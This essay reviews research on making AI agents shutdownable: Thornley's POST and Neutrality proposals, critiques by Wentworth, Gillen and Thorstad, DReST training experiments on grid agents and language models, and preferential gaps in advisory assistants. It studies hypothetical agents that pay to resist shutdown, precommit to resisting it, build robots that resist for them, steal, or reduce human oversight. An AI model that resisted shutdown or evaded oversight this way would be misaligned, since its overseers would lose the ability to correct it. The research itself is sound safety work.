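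Each of these preferences can give the agent a reason to pay. Suppose the utilities of L1, L2 and S are 10, 8 and 9, and one unit of utility is worth 1,000 dollars. If the agent will get L1 unless it stops in June, lowering the chance of stopping then by ten percentage points gains it 0.1 × (10 − 9) = 0.1 units, so it will pay up to 100 dollars to do so. If business is bad and the agent will get L2 unless it stops in June, raising that chance by ten percentage points gains it 0.1 × (9 − 8) = 0.1 units, so it will again pay up to 100 dollars.

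The designer can give S a different utility, but this only changes where the agent has a reason to pay, and how much:

| Utility of S | When the long trajectory is L1 | When the long trajectory is L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Pays up to $100 to cause shutdown | Pays up to $300 to cause it |
| 10 | Pays nothing | Pays up to $200 to cause it |
| 9 | Pays up to $100 to prevent shutdown | Pays up to $100 to cause it |
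| 8 | Pays up to $200 to prevent shutdown | Pays nothing |
| 7 | Pays up to $300 to prevent shutdown | Pays up to $100 to prevent it |

The two payments total 200 dollars if the utility of S is from 8 to 10, and more otherwise.

In the mule's problem, a designer could match agent I by tossing a coin between two complete rankings. That doesn't work here, because every row of the table contains a payment. If she draws the utility of S at random from all the numbers between 7 and 11, the chance of drawing exactly 8 or exactly 10 is zero, so almost every draw gives the agent a reason to pay in both situations. Even drawing 8 or 10 would remove the reason in only one of them. Tossing a coin between 9 and 11 would make S worth 10 on average, the same as L1, but an agent that expected L1 would still pay to prevent shutdown if the coin gave 9 and pay to cause it if the coin gave 11.

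### Preferences only between trajectories of the same length

Thornley proposes training agents that care what happens before shutdown but have no preference about when it comes. He calls this condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST, and sets it out most fully in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025). The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. It prefers L1 to L2, and has a gap between S and each of them.

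The graduate would take job A if the raise were large enough, but no improvement would make this agent prefer an outcome of one length to an outcome of another. Each length is therefore a comparability class in Petersen's sense, so his theorem about the best outcome in each class applies to this agent, although it didn't apply to Lederman's Mira.

Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it would reliably choose X, and has no preference if it would choose between them at random. By this definition, the robot mule that broke ties alphabetically prefers hay. An agent has the gaps Thornley wants if it picks unpredictably between S and L1 and between S and L2, but always takes L1 over L2.

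A more direct approach would be to train the agent never to resist shutdown. Thornley also favours trying this, but doubts that developers can rely on it, because what counts as resisting depends on what people want. For example, an agent that manipulates its user to avoid early shutdown is resisting, but one that avoids it by pleasing its user isn't. To train for POST, developers need to record how long each trajectory lasted, but they don't need to judge which ways of staying switched on are acceptable.

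### From a gap to a refusal to pay

Thornley argues that an agent can pick at random between S and L1 without choosing at random whether to resist shutdown, because a competent agent is never certain which length an option will produce. Resisting might leave a 1% chance of early shutdown and allowing it a 99% chance, but both lengths remain possible either way. If the agent gave some length a probability of zero and updated its beliefs in the standard way, it could never come to believe that length was possible, whatever the later evidence. So once in use, it chooses between gambles that cover the same lengths with different probabilities.

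He argues that an agent satisfying POST will have preferences only between gambles of this kind. Part of the argument uses Negative Dominance, the principle that anyone who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible result of the first to some possible result of the second. Mira violates this principle if she wants her coin flip. If two gambles have no length in common, POST rules out any preference between their results, so the agent can't prefer either gamble. For gambles that share only some lengths, he assumes that the agent's preferences contain no cycles and that, if it has any preferences between such gambles, it has them in the clearest cases. He then shows that preferences in those cases would form a cycle.

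Thornley also expects that competent agents generally won't pay to change the odds of outcomes they have no preference between, because training will discourage waste. Suppose an ice cream shop gives you a free cone and spins a wheel to decide the flavour. If you have no preference between any of the flavours on the wheel, you would decline to pay a dollar to bias it towards one of them. Similarly, a coffee-fetching agent would waste its user's money by paying the barista to hand it the left one of two identical cups.

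Together, these two steps imply a condition he calls Neutrality. Take two gambles that cover the same lengths. If one is at least as good as the other whatever the length turns out to be, and better for some length, the agent reliably chooses it. He illustrates this with a badly trained agent that wants only to make paperclips:

| | Paperclips if it stops early | Paperclips if it stops late | Chance of stopping late | Expected paperclips |
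|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run, finds that allowing shutdown gives one more paperclip for each length, and allows it. It would do so however much resisting improved its chance of running longer.

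The money-making agent likewise refuses to pay 100 dollars to change the chance of stopping in June. The payment would reduce S from 9 to 8.9 and L1 from 10 to 9.9, leaving the agent worse off at both lengths. It refuses whether the payment would make shutdown in June more or less likely, and it does the same if the long trajectory is L2. No complete ranking in the first table produced all four refusals.

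### Ignoring the chances of each length

Neutrality often doesn't settle a choice. Suppose the agent can either earn one dollar now and nothing later, or invest and earn nothing now and three dollars later. Taking the money now is better by one dollar if the agent is shut down early, and investing is better by two if it is shut down late. An agent needs some way to weigh the possible loss from investing against the possible gain, or it will be little use for long projects.

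In 2024, Thornley and Petersen were still looking for a suitable rule. One candidate was to discard every option ruled out by a condition much like Neutrality, then maximise expected utility among the rest. An agent following this rule could still resist shutdown. Suppose allowing shutdown gives utility 1 if the agent stops early and 10 if it stops late, with a 10% chance of stopping late. Resisting gives 0.9 and 10.01, with a 90% chance of stopping late. Because of the extra 0.01, the first step doesn't rule out resisting. The agent then resists, because the expected utility of resisting is about 9.1 and that of allowing shutdown is 1.9.

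The 2025 paper replaces that candidate with Neutrality+. For each length *i*, let X<sub>i</sub> be what gamble X offers if the agent stops at that length, and let u<sub>i</sub> measure the utility. When X and Y cover the same finite set of lengths, the agent reliably chooses X if

Σ u<sub>i</sub>(X<sub>i</sub>) > Σ u<sub>i</sub>(Y<sub>i</sub>).

This formula doesn't use the probability of each length, but it does use the probabilities within each length. In the loophole case, allowing shutdown scores 11 and resisting scores 10.91, so the agent allows shutdown.

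Thornley derives Neutrality+ from Neutrality and several further conditions. The agent's preferences among gambles of any one length must satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, including completeness. Its "at least as good as" judgements must be transitive. If two gambles have the same chances of each length, mixing each with the same third gamble at the same odds must not change whether the agent is indifferent between them.

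The utilities at different lengths also need a common scale. Thornley sets it with a test adapted from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. Suppose the agent has an even chance of stopping early or late, and must choose between a gamble that pays an extra dollar if it stops early and one that pays it if it stops late. If the agent is indifferent, a dollar counts the same at both lengths. The agent never has to compare a short trajectory with a long one, because both gambles offer the same chance of each.

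The choice between taking the dollar and investing shows how the derivation works. Each pair gives the agent's utility if it stops early, then its utility if it stops late. Investing is (0, 3) and taking the dollar is (1, 1). By Neutrality, the agent prefers (0, 3) to a slightly worse gamble, (0, 2.8). If early and late stopping are equally likely in that gamble, the agent is indifferent between it and (1.2, 1.6), which moves 1.2 units from the late case to the early one. By Neutrality again, the agent prefers (1.2, 1.6) to (1, 1). By transitivity, it prefers (0, 3) to (1, 1), so it invests.

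An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ acts like an ordinary utility maximiser that is certain it can't affect when it will be shut down. It doesn't have to believe this, which Thornley counts as an advantage over proposals to give the agent a false belief that it might later correct. The agent can know that a bribe would keep it running until December and still see no reason to pay.

### What is left to pick

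With this rule in place, the agent hardly ever picks when in use. Thornley points out that its preferences are complete over the gambles it will meet there. It picks only when two gambles have exactly the same score, and the slightest improvement to either makes the agent prefer that one. The agent picks between short and long trajectories in training, where developers can offer it a choice between definite lengths.

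The designers still have to choose the common scale. They can make a dollar count for less in short trajectories than in long ones, so that the agent acts as if early shutdown were unlikely. If stopping early has weight w and stopping late has weight 1 − w, taking the dollar scores 1 and investing scores 3(1 − w), so the agent invests if w is less than 2/3. The weights the designers choose constrain every later choice of this kind, much as agent C's ranking does.

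They can avoid an arbitrary choice by basing it on how likely they think early shutdown is. But the weights don't change when the agent learns more. If w is 0.1 and the agent discovers that its owner will almost certainly shut it down tomorrow, it will still make an investment that pays off the day after. Thornley makes a similar complaint about rival proposals whose agents act as if nobody will ever shut them down. Sensible weights reduce the problem but don't remove it.

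We can describe the finished agent as having complete preferences over lists. Each list gives what an option offers if the agent stops after one step, after two steps, and so on, and the agent ranks the lists by their weighted sums. A designer who could write this formula directly into an agent would not need gaps. But developers train advanced agents instead of writing out their preferences, and the case for POST is that it gives developers a simple pattern to train for.

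Even a complete ranking of these lists is not an ordinary utility function over trajectories. Thornley shows that neutral agents violate Independence, a principle that Lederman's puzzle also challenges. In Thornley's example, the agent has a 20% chance of stopping late under the first option and an 80% chance under the second. Both options earn one dollar if it stops early. If it stops late, the first earns six dollars and the second five, so the agent prefers the first.

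Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the agent gets the option it chose or a third one, in which it is certain to stop late with one dollar. If the agent chose the first option and stops late, it has usually got the third option instead, and it earns about 1.83 dollars on average. If it chose the second option and stops late, it earns about 2.78 dollars on average. The agent now prefers the second option. No agent that maximises the expected utility of trajectories, described by their length and earnings, would reverse its preference like this.

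Gillen's claim that preferences over trajectories can produce any behaviour is therefore true only if the trajectories are described in more detail. If the description also includes whether the agent interfered with the button, the designer can penalise interference heavily. But she then has to define interference, the difficulty that led Thornley to look for something simpler.

### A "pressed" plan and an "unpressed" plan

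Wentworth's objection that DSM completes an agent's preferences at time zero is more worrying for the shutdown button. In his exchange with Petersen, he pictured Thornley's agent as a committee with one member for each time at which someone might press the button. Each member cares only about the worlds in which someone presses it at that member's time. Wentworth suspected that the committee would commit at the start to a plan that fixed the probability of each shutdown time, though he didn't yet know exactly what the system would do next.

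Defending a chosen plan is harmless in a mule walking to its hay, but it can be harmful in an agent with a shutdown button. Suppose the agent picks a plan in which nobody presses the button before December, and then acts as if it preferred L1 to S. With utilities of 10 for L1 and 9 for S, it is again willing to pay 100 dollars to lower the chance of stopping in June.

Petersen replied that Thornley's agent doesn't pick arbitrarily between the best outcome with the button pressed and the best with it unpressed. Petersen's post had used arbitrary choice only as a test for whether an agent's preferences permit more than one option. An agent might pick at random if it knew the result of every action and had no other requirements to meet. But Thornley's agent is uncertain when shutdown will come, and it has to meet further requirements on what it does about the button.

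Neutrality shows how such a requirement works. If the agent has been heading for L1 and can pay 100 dollars to protect that plan, it compares 8.9 with 9 and 9.9 with 10, without considering its earlier plan, and keeps the money.

Wentworth then applied his question about revealed preferences to the button. We want the agent to refuse to spend resources on causing or preventing a press of the button, but to spend them on getting better outcomes whether or not it is pressed. If the agent does this across enough pairs of outcomes, its choices reveal a gap, because indifference could explain its refusals for only a few of the pairs. Wentworth concluded that no standard utility maximiser can behave as we want. He still wanted to know whether a capable agent following DSM would keep such a gap. Petersen replied that he hadn't yet worked out formally how an agent would behave if it followed both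 DSM and Thornley's requirements. But his result on unforeseen options encouraged him, because it implies that the best available trajectory of each length stays permissible.

Looking for a gap in the agent's refusals is a better test than asking whether it could have picked another plan, because it depends on what the agent does. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ passes this test whenever accepting an offer means giving something up only to change the chance of shutdown. No assignment of utilities to S, L1 and L2 fits its refusals, even though its ranking of the gambles is complete.

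### Deciding in advance when to be shut down

Wentworth also worried that members of the committee might trade with one another. They could agree to have the button pressed when that outcome was relatively good, and to prevent it otherwise. Gillen quantified a similar worry in his 2024 exchange with Tan. Tan had argued that uncertainty about shutdown was the most important case to consider, and expected agents with gaps between lengths to leave the button alone where agents without them would not. Gillen disagreed.

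In his example, the agent first learns whether it has been lucky. If it keeps running, it gets L1 when lucky and L2 when unlucky, and it has a 90% chance of luck. It can also shut itself down and get S. At first it does this half the time, whatever it has learned. But it could commit beforehand to shutting down whenever it is unlucky, and 44.4% of the time when it is lucky:

| | L1 | L2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
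| Shut down half the time regardless | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Commit in advance | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The overall chance of shutdown stays at 50%, but the agent swaps a 5% chance of L2 for a 5% chance of L1. Thornley's rule favours the commitment, and Gillen argued that DSM does too if the agent sticks to its plans. Shutdown now depends on the agent's luck in a way that suits the agent. Gillen let the agent control the button for simplicity and said that having a person press it would make no difference. Tan promised to think about the example and noted that Thornley's original proposal had discussed such cases as a limitation, under the name "managing the news".

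In the 2025 paper, Thornley accepts that agents satisfying Neutrality+ will sometimes do this, but expects the cost of committing to discourage them. We can calculate how high that cost must be in Gillen's example, using the earlier utilities and weighting the two lengths equally. Without the commitment, the long case is worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 8 = 9.8 and the short case 9, a total of 18.8. With it, the total is 19 minus what the agent pays in each case. The agent will therefore commit if doing so costs less than 0.1, or 100 dollars, in each case.

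Thornley also describes an agent that can build a robot to resist its shutdown if a coin toss brings good news. The agent builds the robot if it is free but not if it costs a dollar. On his figures, it would build the robot at any price below about 42 cents. After the coin toss, the agent wouldn't pay any amount to resist shutdown itself, since resisting would leave it worse off at each trajectory length. The danger comes from anything that lets the agent bind its later behaviour at little loss to itself.

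A strongly resolute agent wouldn't need a robot, because it could decide before the toss to resist if the news was good, and then resist even though it no longer preferred to. Thornley relies on resolute choice to protect agents with gaps from money pumps, so he needs a limited form of it. The agent must stick to a plan when it has no preference between its current options, but not when its current preferences favour leaving the button alone.

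He also expects that agents will seldom hide their commitments. Suppose building the robot openly saves 50 cents but makes immediate shutdown almost certain. The agent ignores that chance of shutdown, so it builds the robot openly, and its owners can see what it is doing and switch it off.

### When resisting pays for itself

The argument that neutral agents allow shutdown assumes that resisting leaves them worse off for at least one length and better off for none. Thornley thinks this is almost always true, because resisting uses time, energy or computing power that the agent could have used for its goals. One exception is when the agent blocks shutdown by accident. For example, a paperclip-making agent might build its factory on top of the only shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. To guard against this, he suggests giving the agent's owners several ways to shut it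 down.

Another exception arises when surviving is evidence of the agent's power. Suppose that resisting shutdown and lasting until the second step would show that the agent was powerful enough to make ten paperclips then instead of two. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, because resisting is now worse if the agent stops early and better if it stops late. Neutrality+ favours resisting, which scores 0 + 10 against 1 + 3 for allowing shutdown. Thornley replies that surviving after hardly trying would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent in his example resists only feebly, raising its chance of lasting from 10% to 10.01%.

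Agents that ignore the chance of shutdown will also take risks that their owners dislike. Thornley describes a money-making agent that can either work for one dollar or steal two. Early shutdown is 99% likely if it steals and 1% likely if it works, and it earns another 100 dollars if it keeps running. Working earns 100 dollars on average, while stealing earns three. The agent still steals, because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not it is shut down early.

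An agent that cares only about money and when it earns it can't avoid stealing without becoming willing to resist shutdown. Thornley shows why with a second case, in which the agent can either spend a dollar's worth of effort disabling the button or concentrate on making money and probably be shut down. If the agent would work instead of stealing, it would also disable the button, since the two choices offer it the same money with the same chances. His remedy is to shut the agent down after a theft and retrain it to care about not stealing. That works for harms that its owners notice and can undo, but they may neither notice the first theft nor be able to undo it.

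## Agents trained to choose at random: what the experiments show

Developers can't write a preferential gap directly into a neural network, so they need a reward that produces one in training. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025) tested such a reward on very simple agents. They named it Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST) and designed it to produce agents that choose the length of a run at random and then do as well as they can within that length. By Thornley's definition, choosing at random between lengths means having no preference between them.

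### How the reward works

The agent does the same task over and over. In each round, the program divides what the agent earned by the most it could have earned in a run of that length, so a perfect short run and a perfect long run both count as 1. It then multiplies the result by

λ<sup>N − (i − 1)/k</sup>.

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the round, k is the number of available lengths, and N is how many times the agent had already chosen the length it picks in this round. Each earlier choice of that length multiplies the reward by λ. The term (i − 1)/k is how many times the agent would have chosen each length before this round if it had spread its choices evenly. The reward is therefore lower than normal for a length the agent has chosen more often than that, and higher for one it has chosen less often.

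Suppose there are two rounds and two lengths, λ is 0.9, and the agent does as well as possible each time. In the first round, the agent earns a reward of 1 whichever length it chooses. In the second, it earns 0.9<sup>0.5</sup>, or 0.949, for repeating that length and 0.9<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 1.054, for switching.

| Chance of a long run in each round | Chance that the two lengths differ | Average total reward |
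|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.949 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.968 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 1.993 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.001 |

An agent that alternated would earn 2.054, but the agent can't observe which round it is in or what it did before, so it has to use the same odds every time. Even odds are the best it can do, and Thornley and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of rounds above one. Over 64 rounds, the number they used in their main experiment, an agent that always chooses the same length earns about 18.8 in total, while one with even odds earns about 66.9 on average.

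### Coins on a grid

The agents moved around small grids, collecting coins. In the main grid, a run ended after four moves unless the agent stepped on a button that added four more. The best coin within reach was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one.

Thornley and colleagues measured usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the average share of coins an agent collects out of those it could reach in a run of the length it chose. Neutrality measures how evenly the agent chooses between lengths, and is the sum of −p log<sub>2</sub> p, where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, an agent that always chooses the same one scores 0, and an agent with even odds scores 1. Odds of about 79 to 21 score 0.75, and odds of 89 to 11 score 0.5. This score is different from Thornley's Neutrality condition, which concerns what an agent will make sacrifices for.

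Ten agents were trained with DReST and ten comparison agents with an ordinary reward, which was the value of each coin collected, regardless of earlier rounds. After 131,072 rounds, the DReST agents pressed the button about half the time, while the comparison agents pressed it almost every time. The DReST agents also chose almost evenly between run lengths in eight other grids. In one of these, the most valuable coin was so hard to find that neither kind of agent learned to fetch it, but the DReST agents still divided their runs between short and long.

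Two of the grids show that these agents pick as they go, whereas Agent I picks a whole plan before it starts. In one grid, the agent follows a fixed path until the last moment and then goes one way or the other at random. In the other, it has several chances to turn towards a short or a long run, and its overall odds are close to even, though the odds at any one square needn't be.

### Larger networks and language models

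Each of those agents learned a single grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) used two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, to train neural networks on 976 grids, then tested them on 200 new ones. They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on written descriptions of similar choices. On 1,000 new prompts, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times, and never chose any of the three worse options. A comparison model chose the best long run every time.

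A fuller version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, posted in June 2026, used two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and prompts about ordinary work. In one prompt, the model is writing a policy memo that can score 7 or 6 if the model keeps to the default running time and 10 or 8 if it asks for longer. The researchers trained the models on 2,048 prompts and tested them on 500 about other kinds of task. After training, the average probability of choosing a long run fell from 0.995 to 0.487 for Qwen and from 0.789 to 0.502 for Llama.

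In this table, the comparison for each language model is the same model before DReST training.

| Agent and test | Neutrality: comparison | Neutrality: DReST | Usefulness: comparison | Usefulness: DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, main grid | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Networks trained with PPO, new grids | 0.00 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Networks trained with A2C, new grids | 0.00 | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
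| Qwen3-8B, new prompts | 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, new prompts | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

The networks trained with DReST were more useful on new grids than the comparison networks, which had done better on the training grids. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST networks from fitting the training grids too closely.

### Is it a gap?

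An agent can choose at random without having a gap in its preferences. Learning agents often act at random early on to discover what works, and some of this exploration could remain at the end of training. The simple agents' results count against that explanation, because only the DReST agents kept varying the length of their runs, although they and the comparison agents started with the same high rate of random moves, which fell to one in a thousand.

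Indifference is harder to rule out and requires the sweetening test. Thornley and colleagues come close to running it by combining results from two grids. In one, the agents chose at random between a short run and a long run, each ending with a coin worth 1. In the other, they chose at random between a short run with a coin worth 1 and a long run with a coin worth 2, although within long runs they always took the coin worth 2. A single agent that did all this would pass the test. But, as they acknowledge, they trained separate agents for each grid, and each agent's choices are consistent with a complete ranking that includes a tie.

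The language models provide better evidence, because one model answers every prompt. In the tests of Llama-3.2-3B, Cullen and colleagues drew the short run's coin value at random from 30 to 50, and the long run's from one more than that up to 55. The long run could therefore be worth 1 to 25 more. If the model were indifferent between a short run worth 40 and a long run worth 41, it would have to prefer a long run worth 50 to that short run. Yet its neutrality averaged 0.97 over the 1,000 prompts, so it must have kept choosing at random over most of this range. This is strong evidence against indifference, although a proper sweetening test would hold one option fixed and improve the other in steps.

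Uncertainty can also make an agent choose at random. In Thompson sampling, a method for learning which option is best, the agent draws a guess about each option's value from its current beliefs and takes the option with the highest guess. A robot mule using this method might go to hay half the time and water the other half if it didn't know which would do it more good. Its preferences would still be complete, since it would want whichever was worth more, and once it learned which that was, it would choose that one every time. A reader of Thornley's 2024 proposal raised Thompson sampling as a case of random choice without incomplete preferences.

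Thornley replied that an agent with a preference would reliably choose the option it preferred. That follows from his definition, but it doesn't distinguish the uncertain mule from one with a gap in its preferences. He also argued, without relying on the word "preference", that random choice between lengths makes it easier to train an agent to meet a condition much like Neutrality, and that this condition is what keeps the agent from resisting shutdown. If he is right, agents trained only to choose lengths at random should become less willing to give something up to change when shutdown comes.

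### Refusing to pay

The June version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports a test of this prediction. In one prompt, the model is drafting a speech for a mayor. It has a 60% chance of being shut down early, in which case the speech scores 4, and a 40% chance of being shut down late, in which case it scores 9. The model can spend time changing these chances to 30% and 70%, but the speech will then score 3 or 8. Doing so raises the average score from 6 to 6.5 but lowers the score by a point whether shutdown comes early or late, so an agent that met the Neutrality condition would refuse.

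Across 500 prompts of this kind, Qwen's average probability of paying was 0.62 before DReST training and 0.30 after it. Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. The share of prompts on which paying was the most likely answer fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama. The training prompts had contained only choices between definite lengths, with no probabilities of this sort.

If training had simply made the models more random, both probabilities would have moved towards one half, but neither stopped there. Cullen and colleagues couldn't rule out this explanation in an earlier test, which offered models a higher expected reward for influencing a human overseer in a way that reduced oversight. The comparison model accepted 91% of the time and the DReST model 47%, close to the 50% expected from choosing between the two options at random.

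Even so, the Neutrality condition requires an agent never to pay, and Qwen still gave paying a probability of 0.30. Llama also became unlikely to change the shutdown time when the change would have improved its score at both lengths, while Qwen tended to make such changes. Llama may have learned a general preference against changing the shutdown time, which an agent with complete preferences could also have.

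How often a model would pay in use also depends on how the user selects its answers. The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to each answer and did not sample answers at random. If a user always took the most likely answer, Qwen would pay on about 1% of these prompts. But it would also stop choosing lengths at random, because each prompt would always produce the same answer.

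### One agent that randomises, or a hundred that don't

Suppose a developer trains 100 agents, 50 that always prefer long runs and 50 that always prefer short ones. If we test each agent once, half the runs will be long, just as we would expect if every agent chose at random with even odds. Adding a better coin to the short run wouldn't change any agent's choice, so the split would stay even. As a group, the agents would pass the sweetening test, although none of them has a preferential gap between short and long runs.

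Testing the same agent repeatedly distinguishes random choice from a mixture of fixed preferences. An agent with even odds chooses the same length ten times in a row with probability 2 × (1/2)<sup>10</sup>, or 1 in 512, while each of the 100 agents with fixed preferences does so every time, which makes their average neutrality 0. Thornley and colleagues scored their ten DReST agents individually before averaging, so the result of 0.99 can't have come from such a mixture. The DReST reward also works against a mixture, because each member would earn 18.8 over 64 rounds instead of 66.9.

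The totals for a single language model could hide a similar mixture if the model always chose the long run on some prompts and always the short run on others. The counts of 436 and 564 are consistent with that pattern, but the average neutrality of 0.97 isn't, because the researchers scored each prompt separately and then averaged the scores.

The difference matters to anyone who uses one of these agents. Fifty of the 100 might give something up to keep running and the other fifty to bring shutdown forward, but each owner would get the same behaviour from her agent every time. She would be in the same position as the owner of an agent C whose designer had tossed a coin between the two rankings.

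### Who sets the odds

Developers who use DReST make part of the arbitrary choice in advance, because the reward fixes the odds that the agent should learn. If there are two possible run lengths, each should have a probability of one half, and if there are three, one third. The agent then picks the length of each run at random while it is running, and one run's length doesn't determine the next.

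Thornley and colleagues argue that the odds don't need to be exactly even, because someone who freely decides by tossing a biased coin would be foolish to pay to bias it further. They also tested training without the division that makes perfect short and long runs count equally. They kept the value of one coin at 1 and varied the other's from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for every value between 0.1 and 10, so the odds in that range were at worst about 89 to 11. They suggest lowering λ if developers can't equalise the rewards even this closely, although low values of λ made training unstable when there were many rounds.

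The reward gives every series of 64 runs a total, so it ranks all such series completely. By this ranking, choosing at random is the best strategy for an agent that can't remember its earlier runs. This fits Gillen's point that a complete ranking can produce any behaviour if it covers enough detail, here whole series of runs. However, the reward doesn't give us a complete ranking of single runs that would explain the language models' choices.

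Even odds are also a disadvantage when the owner cares how long the agent runs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that a DReST agent keeps choosing short runs no matter how many more coins it could collect in long ones. If the best short run yields 1 coin and the best long run 100, an agent with even odds averages 50.5 coins and still gets a perfect score for usefulness. The number of coins lost has no upper limit, although with two possible run lengths such an agent always averages at least half of what it could have collected.

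Thorstad calls this a safety tax, and thinks we need better evidence about why agents resist shutdown before deciding whether to accept it. Cullen and colleagues accept that the average number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness. They avoid that measure because an agent that did well on it would always choose the longer run in their example, and so would have a preference about when it shuts down. An owner who wants only coins doesn't find the two lengths equally acceptable. Each short run gives her fewer coins in exchange for an agent that is meant to leave its off switch alone.

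## An assistant weighing goods its user cannot compare: who breaks the tie, and who draws the gap

The owner of a coin-collecting agent knows what she wants from it. People also ask AI assistants about choices that they can't settle themselves. Suppose a user has two job offers, and her assistant scores each for money and free time. Job X scores 8 for money and 3 for free time, while job Y scores 5 and 7. If money has weight w and free time has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

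- X: 8w + 3(1 − w) = 3 + 5w
- Y: 5w + 7(1 − w) = 7 − 2w

X wins if w is greater than 4/7, or about 0.571.

A designer who wants the assistant to have complete preferences can fix a single weight. With a weight of 0.5, Y wins by 6 to 5.5. A designer who thinks no single weight is correct can give the assistant a range of weights and have it recommend a job only if it wins at every weight in the range.

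With weights from 0.40 to 0.60, Y scores 1.2 points higher at one end of the range and X scores 0.2 higher at the other, so the assistant has a preferential gap. The gap survives sweetening, because adding 0.1 to either job's money score doesn't put that job ahead at every weight. To close the gap, Y's money score would have to rise above 5.33 or X's above 11.

Suppose the designer makes the range 0.40 to 0.57 instead. Y wins at every weight, though by only 0.01 at 0.57, so the assistant must recommend it. The designer wanted to avoid choosing one arbitrary number, but a range requires choosing two, and moving one of them by 0.03 determines whether there is a gap.

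### Where the gap ends

Philosophers have raised the same difficulty about imprecise probabilities. When a person has little evidence, some philosophers represent her belief by a range or set of probabilities instead of one exact number. Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* describes this view as attractive because some evidence seems too unspecific to justify a precise degree of belief. But evidence too vague to single out 0.5 is also too vague to single out 0.40 and 0.60 as the ends of a range. In a note, Elga mentions a suggestion that the range itself should have vague boundaries. That may describe a person's beliefs better, but it can leave unclear whether she has a gap, and a program must still act.

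Defenders of ranges can reply that a rough range is less arbitrary than a single number. *Should you go with your best guess* describes someone who has thought for a long time about whether pausing AI development would raise or lower the risk of an existential catastrophe. If forced to guess, she would say lower, but the guess feels so arbitrary that she wonders whether she has to make one. A range lets her decline, even if its ends are only approximate. Rinard, in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, conjectures that no formal representation of belief can be both fully accurate and maximally specific. If Rinard is right, some inaccuracy at the ends of a range is unavoidable, and replacing the range with a single number wouldn't remove it.

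The example of the two jobs supports this reply. If the designer moves a single weight from 0.57 to 0.58, the assistant switches from recommending Y to recommending X, whereas if she moves the top of a range by the same amount, it only switches from recommending Y to recommending neither. A small mistake in setting a range therefore does less damage. But every pair of jobs has its own tipping point, so the advice some user gets will depend on where the designer ends the range.

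### Rules that change gradually

Another response is to get rid of the sudden jump. Magnus Vinding argued for degrees of justification in an essay that shared second place in a competition about such problems, as Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results*. A simple rule of this kind takes the share of the range in which Y wins and subtracts the share in which X wins. Support for Y then falls steadily as the designer raises the top of the range:

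| Weights on money | If every weight must agree | Degree of support |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.57 | Recommend Y | 1 for Y |
| 0.40 to 0.58 | No preference | 0.90 for Y |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | No preference | 0.71 for Y |
| 0.40 to 0.70 | No preference | 0.14 for Y |
| 0.40 to 0.80 | No preference | 0.14 for X |

The assistant still has to turn these degrees into advice. If it always recommends the job with more support, it acts exactly as it would with a single weight in the middle of the range, so its preferences are complete again. If it recommends a job only when the support is at least 0.8, the jump moves to where the top of the range is about 0.59. An assistant that only gives advice can avoid both problems by telling the user how strongly it leans towards Y, but an agent that has to accept one of the offers can't.

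The degrees also depend on how the designer writes down the range. The range from 0.40 to 0.70 gives Y slightly more support. We could describe the same range by how many points of free time one point of money is worth, which is w/(1 − w). The range then runs from 0.67 to 2.33, and X wins above 1.33. That is 60% of the range, so the same rule now gives X 0.2 more support than Y, even though the jobs and the acceptable trade-offs haven't changed. I think this is a serious problem for the simple rule, since it replaces one arbitrary choice with another that is harder to notice.

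### Can an agent tell that a choice is hard?

So far, the designer has given the assistant a range. Most systems that pursue several objectives don't have one. Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that these systems therefore can't identify hard choices, meaning choices between options separated by a preferential gap.

Wang considers the two usual methods. One adds up the objectives using fixed weights, which always produces a winner or an exact tie. The other, Pareto optimisation, lists every option that can't be improved on one objective without losing something on another. X and Y would both be on that list, but so would many pairs that nobody finds hard to choose between, such as Wang's example of preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. The list can also contain options that the user ranks exactly level, so it doesn't distinguish gaps from preferences or from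 indifference.

As a remedy, Wang proposes an ensemble, a group of reward models that weight the objectives slightly differently. The agent prefers an option if all the models rank it first, and the choice counts as hard if they disagree. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare a person with incomplete preferences to a jury whose members each hold one permissible ranking. For the two jobs, two models with weights of 0.40 and 0.60 are enough, because whenever they agree, any model with a weight between theirs would give the same result.

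Each model in the ensemble is an ordinary optimiser, so Wang's argument shows a limit of common designs, not of optimisation in general. Wang accepts that the problem may be solvable, but has not tested whether the ensemble would work in practice. The designer must also still choose which models to include, which raises the same problem as choosing the ends of the range.

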